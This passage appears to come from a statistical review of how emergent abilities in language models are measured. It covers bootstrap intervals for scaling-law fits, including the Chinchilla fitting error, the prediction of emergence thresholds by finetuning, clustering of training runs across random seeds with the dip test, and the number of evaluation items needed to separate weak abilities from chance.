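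Resampling at the level of runs accounts for the scatter of trained models around the curve. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, do this with a wild bootstrap for power laws fitted to the loss of small language models. They keep every size fixed, flip the sign of each residual at random, and refit the power law, repeating this 4,000 times. They then adjust the ends of the interval for bias and skewness.

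The residuals reflect everything that moves a plotted model's loss off the curve, including its seed. However, each plotted loss is the best from three seeds and a range of learning rates, so the interval describes the scatter among tuned models, not single runs. Barkeshli and colleagues also warn that nearly all their fitted values depend on the range of sizes they include. They say an interval should in principle account for this dependence too, but leave that to later work.

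Flipping signs independently assumes that the errors of different models are unrelated. If several runs share a cause of error, the researcher should resample them together. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) do this in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, a study of looped models, which pass text through the same block of layers several times. They estimate an exponent that would be 1 if each repetition were worth as much as a block of new layers, and 0 if repetition added nothing. Their 116 training runs fall into 24 groups, one for each combination of six compute budgets and four architectures. In a block bootstrap, they draw whole groups with replacement and refit the formula to each sample. The estimate is 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53.

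Schwethelm and colleagues also refitted the formula to the smaller and larger budgets separately, to check for something the resampling could miss. They got 0.44 and 0.49, both inside the interval. Like Wang and Xia, they used 200 resamples. Only about five of these fall beyond each end of a 95% interval, so the endpoints are rough estimates.

| Unit of resampling | Uncertainty the interval covers | Uncertainty it leaves out |
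|---|---|---|
| Evaluation items | Choice of test questions | Seeds, training settings, spacing of sizes |
| Runs, or their residuals | Scatter of individual models around the curve | Errors that several runs share, spacing of sizes |
| Groups of runs | Errors shared within a group | Errors shared by all groups, such as one training recipe |

For a breakpoint, the natural group to resample is the whole run when there are many checkpoints from each of several training runs, and the family when there are many model families. Resampling whole models or groups works poorly when there are only a few. If a researcher draws eight models with replacement from the eight in the example, at least one of the fourth and fifth is missing 59% of the time, and the gap around the break is then wider than in the real data. Having several seeds at each size allows the researcher to keep the sizes fixed and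 resample seeds within each one, and also to check whether runs of the same size fall into separate clusters.

### An interval that would have needed 600,000 runs

Even a suitable bootstrap can fail because of how it is computed. The best-known case is the scaling law behind DeepMind's Chinchilla. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the standard formula for loss to more than 400 training runs and used it to estimate how the best model size grows with compute. They reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent.

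Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of the scaling exponent. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published plot, reading each loss from the colour of its point. They drew 240 runs with replacement 4,000 times and refitted the formula each time. The standard error of the exponent was 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, some 50 times the reported width. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the original would need about 2,500 times as many runs. That is 600,000 runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably trained fewer than 500.

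A Chinchilla lead author later explained that the team's software had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. This made the quantity being minimised so small that the optimiser stopped early, both in the main fit and in the bootstrap. The parameters barely moved from their starting values in each refit, so the refits agreed closely.

The narrow interval was also too low. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the exponent at 0.513, about three of their standard errors above it. The faulty fit implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the corrected fit implies about 20, which matches how DeepMind trained Chinchilla and the results of Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods.

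The same failure happens more easily with a breakpoint, because the likelihood can have several peaks. Barkeshli and colleagues start each refit from the original solution, which is reasonable for a single power law. For the bent line in the eight-model data, this could keep every refit near the third model, without testing a breakpoint near the sixth. Each refit should search all locations again. If the interval for a jump is narrower than the distance between the neighbouring models, either the precision comes from an assumption about the curve's shape or something has gone wrong.

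### Predicting the loss at which an ability appears

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, estimate loss thresholds like the one that Du and colleagues reported, but with intervals, and try to do so before any model has crossed them. They describe a score as a function of pretraining loss ℓ with a single kink:

$$\text{score}=A\cdot\max(E-\ell,\,0)+B$$

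The score stays at a floor *B* until the loss falls to *E*, then rises linearly with slope *A*. The aim is to predict *E*, called the point of emergence. If all the available models are still at the floor, their ordinary scores show only that *E* is lower than the losses reached so far.

Finetuning supplies the missing information. It means training a finished model, or a checkpoint, a little further on examples of one task. Snell and colleagues found that finetuned models also stay at a floor and then improve, but the improvement starts at a higher loss, in other words in weaker models. With more finetuning examples, it starts in weaker models still. They describe the shift with a formula in the number of examples *D*:

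$$E(D)=k\,(\log D)^{\alpha}+C$$

They substitute this for *E* in the first formula and fit all the constants together to the scores of many finetuned checkpoints. They give more weight to results with few examples because these are closest to the case of interest. To predict the threshold without finetuning, they set *D* to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt.

They tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The fit used only six to nine checkpoints of the smallest model, each finetuned on subsets of the task data that varied in size. They estimated the true threshold by fitting the kink to ordinary scores from all three models. The four tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. The table gives losses in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

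| Task | Predicted threshold | Threshold from all models | Error | 90% posterior interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 0.190 |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 0.044 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 0.062 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 0.092 |

All four maximum-likelihood predictions are within 0.1 nats, the limit that Snell and colleagues set for success. This is a good result for predictions made from models near the floor, but 0.1 nats is also the difference between Meta's 13-billion-parameter and 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 models.

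The intervals are less convincing than the predictions. Only two of the four contain the threshold estimated from all the models. If each interval had a 90% chance of containing the threshold and the tasks were independent, two or more of the four would miss it about 5% of the time. In two further fits for MMLU, with loss measured on a different text collection, the intervals contained the threshold. Six intervals are too few to show whether the method is reliable, and the thresholds they are compared with are also estimates, without intervals of their own.

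A more specific reason to distrust the widths is that they depend on how the sampler was tuned. Snell and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from the posterior, with a uniform prior, using an algorithm that visits parameter values more often where the fit is good. A setting called the temperature controls how far the algorithm moves into poor fits. They found the sampler extremely unstable without tuning this setting, so they tried seven values, each a tenth of the one before, and kept the highest at which the samples centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate.

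In an ordinary posterior, the amount of noise in the scores determines the temperature. Near a parabolic peak, the posterior's width grows with the square root of the temperature, so moving one step along the list of temperatures changes the interval's width by a factor of about three. A rule based on where the samples are centred can't show whether their spread is correct. On GSM8K, the maximum-likelihood prediction lies just outside its own interval.

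Snell and colleagues also ran a bootstrap with 1,000 resamples of the finetuning results and judged its intervals fairly similar to the posterior intervals. They are similar on MMLU, but on GSM8K the bootstrap interval is 0.058 nats wide, less than a third of the width of the posterior interval, and on CommonsenseQA it is more than twice as wide. The bootstrap intervals also miss the threshold on MMLU and CoLA. Neither method accounts for variation between training runs, because every checkpoint in the fit came from one run.

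Their tests of design choices show that the intervals leave out some uncertainty. Some choices made little difference, such as setting *D* to the number of examples in the prompt or to twice that number. Replacing log *D* with *D* in the formula generally made predictions worse. The choice of finetuning data could make a very large difference. They drew two random samples of examples at each size, and on CommonsenseQA the first sample alone gave an error of 1.557 nats, compared with 0.035 for the second. On CoLA, leaving out the two smallest sizes raised the error from 0.064 to 0.634 nats, with a 90% posterior range for the error of 0.577 to 0.711. A narrow interval around a badly wrong prediction is expected when resampling leaves out the main source of error.

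Snell and colleagues leave out the latest checkpoints to measure how far ahead the method can predict. On MMLU, the first model past the threshold used 4.3 times as much compute as the most advanced checkpoint in a successful fit. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

For GSM8K, three of the checkpoints in the fit were already past the threshold estimated from all the models. Nobody could have known this without the larger models, because the three scored below 3%, and always giving the most common answer in the training data scores 2.6%. Snell and colleagues reply that the method still works without these checkpoints. Leaving out the last three raises the error to 0.110 nats, just outside the limit, and leaving out a fourth lowers it to 0.044, within the limit. The figure of 3.9 relies on the fit that leaves out four, although the fit that leaves out three failed.

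The final experiment produced a prediction that could not be checked. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved only 0.16%. The method put the threshold at a loss of 1.361 nats, with a posterior interval of 1.324 to 1.386. This corresponds to a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a posterior range of 244 to 509 billion and a bootstrap range of 225 to 830 billion. The interval looks narrow in loss but spans a factor of two to four in parameters, because loss falls slowly with size. Even these ranges leave out uncertainty in the conversion from loss to size, which relies on a curve with three adjustable constants fitted to four models.

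## Variation between training runs and tests for two clusters

Most scaling curves have one training run at each size, and tests such as the sup-F test treat the differences between seeds as small errors around a curve. Their results can be badly wrong if some runs of a given size learn a skill and others never do. A sudden rise could then be a jump, a kink, a steep smooth curve, or a fourth possibility, in which each run either has the skill or lacks it and the share of runs that have it rises smoothly with scale.

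### A mixture of failed and successful runs

Let *q*(*x*) be the share of runs at scale *x* that succeed. The scores *y* of many runs at that scale then follow a mixture distribution:

$$f_x(y)=(1-q(x))\,f_{\text{fail}}(y)+q(x)\,f_{\text{success},x}(y)$$

The two components are the score distributions of failed and successful runs, with averages μ_F and μ_S. The overall average score is (1 − *q*)μ_F + *q*μ_S, which changes smoothly if *q* and μ_S do.

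Suppose a developer trains one model at each of five sizes. The chance of success is 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, from the smallest size to the largest. Successful runs score 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40%, while failed runs score 5% at every size. The average over many seeds would rise smoothly from 12.5% to 36.5%, but the developer sees only one of these curves:

| Shape of the curve | Example of the five scores | Probability |
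|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise (every run succeeds) | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | 15% |
| One jump | 5, 5, 30, 35, 40 | 31% |
| At least one fall | 20, 5, 30, 35, 40 | 54% |

In the remaining 0.1% of cases, every run fails. GPT-3's addition score of 8.4% at 13 billion parameters is likewise a single draw.

### Hundreds of seeds at each size

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence for this account in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to count and to add, using 250 random seeds per model size for counting and 200 for addition. The test problems were longer than any in training. For addition, they trained models on numbers of up to 35 digits, tested them on 40-digit numbers, and gave credit only for exactly correct answers.

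At many sizes, the scores fell into a low cluster and a high one. Zhao and colleagues picked out the seeds with the most abrupt and the most linear curves on the counting task, and these two curves look like evidence for opposite theories. But the same seed produces unrelated starting values in networks of different sizes, so each curve amounts to one random draw per size. The two seeds are extremes chosen from 250, so they show that chance can produce such curves but not how often it does.

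As the addition models grew, the most frequent score jumped from the low cluster to the high one. The average score, the share of runs above 20% accuracy, and the average score of those runs all changed more gradually. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where successful runs appeared abruptly. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task, which lies well below the size at which most runs succeed. The mixture account is therefore compatible with a real threshold, but at a smaller size than a plot of single runs would suggest.

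The data show only roughly how gradual the change is. With 200 seeds, the 95% interval for a success share near one half is about plus or minus 7 percentage points. The networks had only eight different depths, from 1 to 12 layers, and depth can't vary by less than one layer.

On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks became wider. Accuracy among successful runs (here, those above 50%) kept rising, so the average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded. Some U-shaped scaling curves may have the same cause.

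Exact-match scoring can make gradual progress look abrupt, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure. For each test problem, they took the highest loss on any token of the answer, then averaged over problems. The addition runs still formed two clusters. On counting, the failed runs were more spread out, forming only a wide bump even in the clearest case.

In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models on English sentences, with 80 seeds per condition, and tested whether the models turned statements into questions by the correct grammatical rule or by a simpler wrong one. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. But when the researchers varied the training data instead of model size, average accuracy jumped from near 0 to 80% once a tenth of the relevant sentences favored the correct rule. So the average does not always change smoothly when only some runs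 learn a skill.

### Evidence from larger models

The networks in the counting and addition experiments have at most about 50 million parameters, estimated by a standard rule of thumb. Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated this with Qwen2.5, an open model family. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times per condition, although an appendix gives 20 seeds per mixture for its plots of the larger model.

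With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies of the 500-million-parameter model scored near zero. With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around chance or better. Guessing gives 25%, so a score near zero means a model is not producing valid answers. The two clusters mainly separate models that relearned the answer format from models that did not.

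With 10% MMLU questions, all copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better. This is consistent with the share of successful copies rising with model size, but the larger model also went through its training data five times and the smaller one only twice. Two sizes are also too few to show a smooth rise. All the copies share the layers that Qwen's developers had already trained, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much full training runs would differ.

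Studies that repeat full training runs with different seeds have mixed results. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) collected ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks was mostly consistent across seeds. They looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the average for their size and found only two among the fifty, both with sudden spikes in training loss. This rule can catch a single run far from the rest, but not an even split into two clusters, because every run is then only about one standard deviation from the average.

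*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also studied ten Pythia runs at each of these five sizes, but scored them on single prompts, such as one that requires continuing a repeated sequence. Some runs of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

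The two findings can both be true. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often runs of the same size chose the same answers and found agreement of only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Runs with similar accuracy therefore differ in which questions they get right. If luck separately determines whether a run learns each narrow skill, the gains and losses largely cancel in a broad benchmark, and clusters appear only in scores on individual skills.

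Clusters can also appear because some training runs failed. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight runs with the same settings failed to train properly. Their perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, compared with 19.0 to 19.7 for the other five. Performance on any skill would probably look uneven across those eight models. Zhao and colleagues have good evidence against this explanation for the Qwen models, because the distribution of training loss across the 80 copies had a single peak.

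### Hartigan's dip test

Two clusters in a histogram may be an accident of sampling. Zhao and colleagues checked for this with the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan introduced in *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (1985). The test's null hypothesis is that the distribution has a single peak.

The test works with the cumulative distribution *F*ₙ(*y*), the share of the *n* runs that score *y* or less. If a distribution has one peak, its cumulative curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. Two clusters instead make the curve steep, then flat, then steep again. The dip is the distance from the observed curve to the nearest curve *G* of the single-peak kind:

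$$\text{dip}=\min_{G}\;\max_{y}\,\lvert F_n(y)-G(y)\rvert$$

MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2012) proves that the dip is never more than 1/4, which it reaches when the runs split evenly into two tight clusters. If the clusters are tight but unequal in size, the dip is about half the share of runs in the smaller one. For example, if a fifth of the runs succeed, the dip is about 0.1.

To get a p-value, the researcher draws many samples of *n* values from a uniform distribution and counts how often a sample's dip is at least as large as the dip in the real data. The uniform distribution has no pronounced peak, and in large samples it is the single-peaked distribution easiest to mistake for a two-peaked one. The standard tables use about a million samples for each *n*, according to MIT's *Comments on the Unadjusted Dip Test Quantile Table* (2012).

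Zhao and colleagues report *p* < 0.001 for the smaller Qwen model's loss on MMLU when MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data. A formula in MIT's *Dip Handout II* (2015), fitted to samples of 500 or more, suggests that 80 runs need a dip of about 0.076 to reach that level. If the runs formed two tight clusters, the smaller would have to contain at least 13 of the 80. The result is strong evidence against a single peak and would survive a Bonferroni correction for several dozen conditions. But it covers only one model size and one data mixture, so it provides no evidence about how the success share changes with scale.

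The number of peaks, unlike the presence of a jump, also depends on the units of the score. If the log-odds of the runs' accuracies follow a single bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3, nearly a quarter of the runs score below 10% and nearly a quarter above 90%, so the accuracies have two peaks. It was therefore useful to test the loss as well as accuracy, and a test on log-odds would be a further check.

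The dip test rarely gives false positives because its reference distribution is such a hard case. In simulations reported in *Z-Dip* (Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti, 2025), it rejected a single peak in only 0.3% of bell-shaped samples of 20 to 50 observations. It detected two clusters in 99% of samples with an even split and 97% with a 70:30 split, but the cluster centres were 12 and 8 standard deviations apart, respectively. An even mixture of two equally wide bell curves has only one peak if their centres are less than two standard deviations apart, so the test cannot tell that it contains two clusters.

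Some tests are more sensitive than the dip test. *Modeling the Metallicity Distribution of Globular Clusters* (2010) applied both the dip test and a bootstrap test of one bell curve against two to star clusters in our galaxy. The dip test gave a p-value of 0.10 and the bootstrap test gave 0.001. But the bootstrap test assumes bell-shaped components, so it can also give a low p-value for a single skewed cluster of values. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015) keeps the dip but replaces the uniform distribution with a single-peaked curve fitted to the data, which makes the test more sensitive in small samples.

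### Effects on a breakpoint test

A mixture violates two assumptions behind the usual p-values for a breakpoint, that errors are bell-shaped and equally large at every scale. If σ is the standard deviation within each cluster, the variance of a single run's score is

$$\sigma^2+q(1-q)(\mu_S-\mu_F)^2$$

With clusters 25 points apart and σ = 1 point within each cluster, the standard deviation across runs is 1 point when every run fails or every run succeeds, 7.6 points when a tenth succeed and 12.5 points when half do. With an even split, the average lies midway between the clusters, and no run scores near it. The errors are therefore largest in the middle of the transition, where the curve is most likely to look discontinuous.

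This can produce many false positives. For example, if the shares of successful runs at eight equally spaced sizes are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, and failed runs score about 5% and successful ones about 30%, the average score lies exactly on a straight line. The null hypothesis of the sup-F test is then true. With one run per size, there is a 31% chance that the smallest three, four or five models all fail and the rest all succeed. In each of those cases *F* is far above the Bonferroni threshold of 13.5, so the test gives a false positive 31% of the time, when it should do so at most 5% of the time.

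Resampling the residuals would not correct this, because the researcher can't tell from one run per size that the errors form two clusters. With several seeds at each size, the researcher can analyse the share of runs that succeed separately from the scores of those runs. A jump in either would be a more specific finding than a jump in a curve of single runs. But the comparison needs many seeds. If two of ten runs succeed at one size and five of ten at the next, an exact test of the difference gives *p* = 0.35.

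### How many seeds reveal both outcomes

Simply noticing that there are two outcomes takes fewer seeds. If each run succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance that *n* runs include at least one success and one failure is

$$1-q^n-(1-q)^n$$

| Seeds | Half of runs succeed | A quarter succeed | A tenth succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 56% | 27% |
| 5 | 94% | 76% | 41% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 94% | 65% |
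| 22 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 90% |

The same figures apply when failure is the rarer outcome. Three failures in three training runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, so they are weak evidence that models of that size can't learn the skill.

A few seeds also give a poor estimate of the spread. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. Even that interval assumes that scores follow a bell curve. In *Below the Noise Floor*, Sumit, Ul Haque and Sadeque (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose the right software function for a request. With one training method, three seeds averaged 57.1% with a standard deviation of 48.7 points, so one standard deviation above the average is 106%, although scores can't exceed 100%. One run had scored 0.9% and the other two averaged 85%.

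A low score and a high one do not establish two clusters either. With another method, Sumit and colleagues got scores of 31.5, 48.7, 62.2, 81.1 and 82.0%. They describe these as two-peaked because two runs fell below their cutoff of 55%, but the gap across the cutoff is smaller than the next gap on either side. Five scores like these could easily come from one wide cluster.

Confirming a rare second cluster takes far more runs than seeing one member of it. If exactly a tenth of runs succeed and both clusters are tight, the dip statistic is about 0.05. The formula from MIT implies that a dip of this size becomes significant at the 0.05 level only with about 105 seeds. The largest models in the earlier multi-seed collections that van der Wal and colleagues list have 7 billion parameters, with ten seeds.

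## How many evaluation items are needed

Even with the seed fixed, a score only estimates what a model can do, because a test has a limited number of items. Claims of emergence start from scores near zero or chance, where tests of the usual size often can't distinguish a weak ability from none.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Let *p* be a model's true accuracy, the share it would get right on an endless supply of similar items. Each item scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so the variance of one item's score is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). If the items are independent, the average over *m* of them has a variance *m* times smaller. The standard error is its square root:

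$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

For a model at 50%, this is 5 percentage points with 100 items and 0.5 points with 10,000.

When a model's accuracy is near zero, the standard error is small in percentage points but large relative to the accuracy. The standard error divided by the accuracy is about 1/√(*mp*), where *m* is the number of items, *p* is the accuracy, and *mp* is the expected number of correct answers. Reducing the standard error to about a fifth of the accuracy takes 25 correct answers, or 25,000 items for a model that solves one problem in a thousand.

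### Scores of zero

A model with accuracy *p* gets all *m* items wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper 95% bound on the accuracy of a model that scored zero:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/m}\approx\frac{3}{m}$$

If a model answers none of n items correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true accuracy is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from −ln 0.05 = 2.996. A model with no correct answers out of 100 could therefore still have a true accuracy of 3%.

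If its true accuracy is 0.1%, it scores zero on a 100-item test 90% of the time. Suppose six models of increasing size have true accuracies that quadruple at each step, which is a straight line on a logarithmic axis:

| True accuracy | Probability of scoring zero on 100 items | Items for a 95% chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025% | 98% | 12,000 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 3,000 |
| 0.4% | 67% | 750 |
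| 1.6% | 20% | 186 |
| 6.4% | 0.1% | 46 |
| 25.6% | under 0.1% | 11 |

The three smallest models all score zero 59% of the time. A typical set of scores is 0, 0, 0, 2, 6 and 26%, which looks like an ability that is absent from half the models and then rises sharply.

Scores of zero also complicate curve fitting, because zero has no logarithm and no log-odds. Leaving out the models that scored zero biases the remaining scores upward. For example, if a model with a true accuracy of 0.1% gets one item right out of 100, its score of 1% is ten times too high. Fitting the curve by likelihood avoids the problem, because a count of zero has a well-defined probability under any curve.

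The usual 95% confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails here because the standard error is calculated from the observed score, so a score of zero gives an interval of zero width. For the model at 0.1%, a 100-item test gives an interval that contains the true accuracy less than 10% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated models with true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With 100 items, the intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They consider the usual interval adequate for tests with thousands of items, but even thousands can be too few when accuracy is near zero. The smallest GPT-3 model solved 3 of 2,000 addition problems, and its interval runs from −0.02%, an impossible accuracy, to 0.32%.

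Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error from each candidate accuracy *p* instead of the observed score *p̂*. It keeps every *p* for which

$$|\hat p-p|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

For 3 correct out of 2,000, the Wilson interval is 0.05% to 0.44%. For none out of 100, it is 0 to 3.7%. (The upper end is above 3% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.)

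A small test is imprecise even with a better interval. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested how long a chain of deductions models can follow, with 20 trials at each of eight lengths. They report Wilson intervals, and even a perfect score of 20 out of 20 gives an interval of 84% to 100%. For their smaller models, they stopped testing longer chains once accuracy fell below 95%. A model with a true accuracy of 95% at every length would score below 95% at any given length 26% of the time, and testing would stop before the longest chain 88% of the time. Most of their models stayed near 100% on this task, and false stops are rarer at that accuracy.

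### Chance level on multiple-choice items

Guessing makes a weak ability much harder to detect. Suppose a model knows 2.7% of the answers on a test with four options per item and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is 27%, against a chance level of 25%. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 threshold to detect the difference with 80% power, the number of items must be

$$m=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}+0.84\sqrt{0.27\times0.73}}{0.27-0.25}\right)^2\approx 3{,}700$$

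The term with 1.96 sets how far above 25% a score must be to count as significant. The term with 0.84 adds enough margin that a model with a true accuracy of 27% would pass that mark 80% of the time. If the same model had to write out its answers and could never get one right by guessing, 60 items would give it an 80% chance of at least one correct answer, and a single correct answer would be enough to prove some ability.

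The number of items needed to distinguish a model's accuracy from chance is proportional to the inverse square of the gap between them. When chance is 25%, a model with 30% accuracy requires about 600 items, and one with 26% requires about 15,000, slightly more than the 14,042 in MMLU. On a 1,000-item test, a three-point rise could look like a flat stretch of scores around 25%.

### Related items and shared items

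Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so the group carries less information than the same number of independent items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, corrects for this by adding a term for every pair of items in the same group:

$$SE_{\text{grouped}}^2=SE^2+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{\text{groups}}\;\sum_{i\ne j}(s_i-\bar s)(s_j-\bar s)$$

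Here *s*ᵢ is the score on item *i* and *s̄* is the average score. The products tend to cancel if scores within a group are unrelated, while each group counts as a single item if scores are identical within every group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one, so the questions were about as informative as 1,030 independent ones. GPT-3's randomly drawn addition problems don't need this correction.

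Comparing two models on the same items reduces the noise, since an unusually hard set of items lowers both scores. The variance of the difference between models A and B is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models of similar accuracy answered the same items, the variance of the difference in their accuracy was usually about *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*, where *p* is their accuracy and *m* is the number of items. This is half of what it would be if they answered separate sets of items. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using the same items lowers the smallest significant difference between two models with accuracy near 50% from 11 percentage points to 8.

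Miller calculates that 969 items are enough to detect a three-point difference between two models with 80% power, assuming that each item's score is a probability and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, however, the formula gives 727 items. Wang's rule implies about 2,200 items when each item has one right-or-wrong answer and accuracies are near 50%.

Asking for several answers to each item also helps, up to a point. If *p*ᵢ is the model's probability of solving item *i*, and the test averages *K* answers per item, the variance of the score is

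$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right)$$

Var(*p*ᵢ) reflects the choice of items, so extra answers don't reduce it. In Miller's example, with *p*ᵢ spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per item cut the total variance by a third, and more answers can cut it by at most two thirds. On HumanEval, Wang found that combining averaging with pairing lowers the smallest significant difference to between 2 and 4 points.

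On very small tests, chance variation in individual answers can be a serious problem. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, including some where one question is worth 2.5 to 3.3 points. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs of the same model. Independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points, so something else must contribute to the highest figures.

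### Larger test sets for GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that too few items made GPT-3's smaller models look incapable of arithmetic. They define a test's resolution as the smallest score above zero, which is one divided by the number of items. A model whose true accuracy equals the resolution still scores zero 37% of the time. They generated additional problems for their two arithmetic tasks and plotted exact match on a logarithmic axis. All four GPT-3 models scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as their formula for exact match predicts. They don't say how many problems they added.

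Berti and colleagues object that the plots have no error bounds and that nobody ran a statistical test. They also object to the logarithmic scale, which makes the step from 10% to 100% the same height as the step from 0.1% to 1%. A curve can therefore look smooth even though accuracy climbs from under 10% to nearly 100% at the end. This is a fair criticism of the word "smooth". The larger tests are still good evidence that the small models have some of the ability, but they can't make up for the missing model sizes.

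On three-digit addition, guessing would solve about 2 of the 2,000 problems. In the published counts, the 350-million-parameter model solved 9, which is above chance with *p* = 0.0002, and every larger model also beats chance at the 0.05 threshold. The smallest model solved 3, and guessing would do at least as well about a third of the time. If the smallest model's true accuracy is 0.15%, showing that it is above the chance level of 0.1% with 80% power would take about 36,000 problems.

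### Sampling until a problem is solved

A computer can generate any number of addition problems, but people have to write the items for most other tests. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore tests a model on the same item many times. Its method, PassUntil, samples answers until *r* of them are correct, with *r* as low as 1 or 2. If this takes *K* answers, the estimated probability of solving the item is *r*/*K*. Sampling stops after 10,000 answers per item on HumanEval and 100,000 on other tasks, so the method can detect success rates as low as about one in 100,000.

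With such a small *r*, the estimate is rough and on average too high. If a model solves an item once in a thousand attempts and *r* is 1, the average value of 1/*K* is about seven times the true rate. The formula (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1), with *r* at least 2, is unbiased. This bias may not affect their HumanEval results, because the estimates they list for two HumanEval problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that they sampled a fixed number of answers.

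Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on code and text. If loss follows a power law in the number of parameters *N*, the success rate should be exp(−*cN*^(−α)), which is the exact-match formula with the answer length included in *c*. Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

$$F(N)=\ln(-\ln(\text{success rate}))=\ln c-\alpha\ln N$$

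The formula was fitted to the smaller models and used to predict the largest model's success rate, both on the whole test and on each item.

| Test | Actual | Whole-test prediction | Item-by-item prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
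| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The highlighted item-by-item prediction, for the code series, is off by only 0.05% of the actual value. The other three are off by 2 to 19%, which is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy. This is still impressive for abilities that ordinary scoring would mostly miss. The largest model, for example, would score zero about 90% of the time if it gave one answer to each of the 41 Emoji Movie items.

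Hu and colleagues also use the straight line to define emergence. A task follows the scaling law if *F* is linear in ln *N*. If *F* is concave, meaning it falls ever more steeply as models grow, they call this accelerated emergence. The bend in GPT-3's addition scores at around 6.7 billion parameters is an example. The definition does not require a jump in the curve.

They found concave curves on five of eight tasks that involve an unusual pattern, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts per question.

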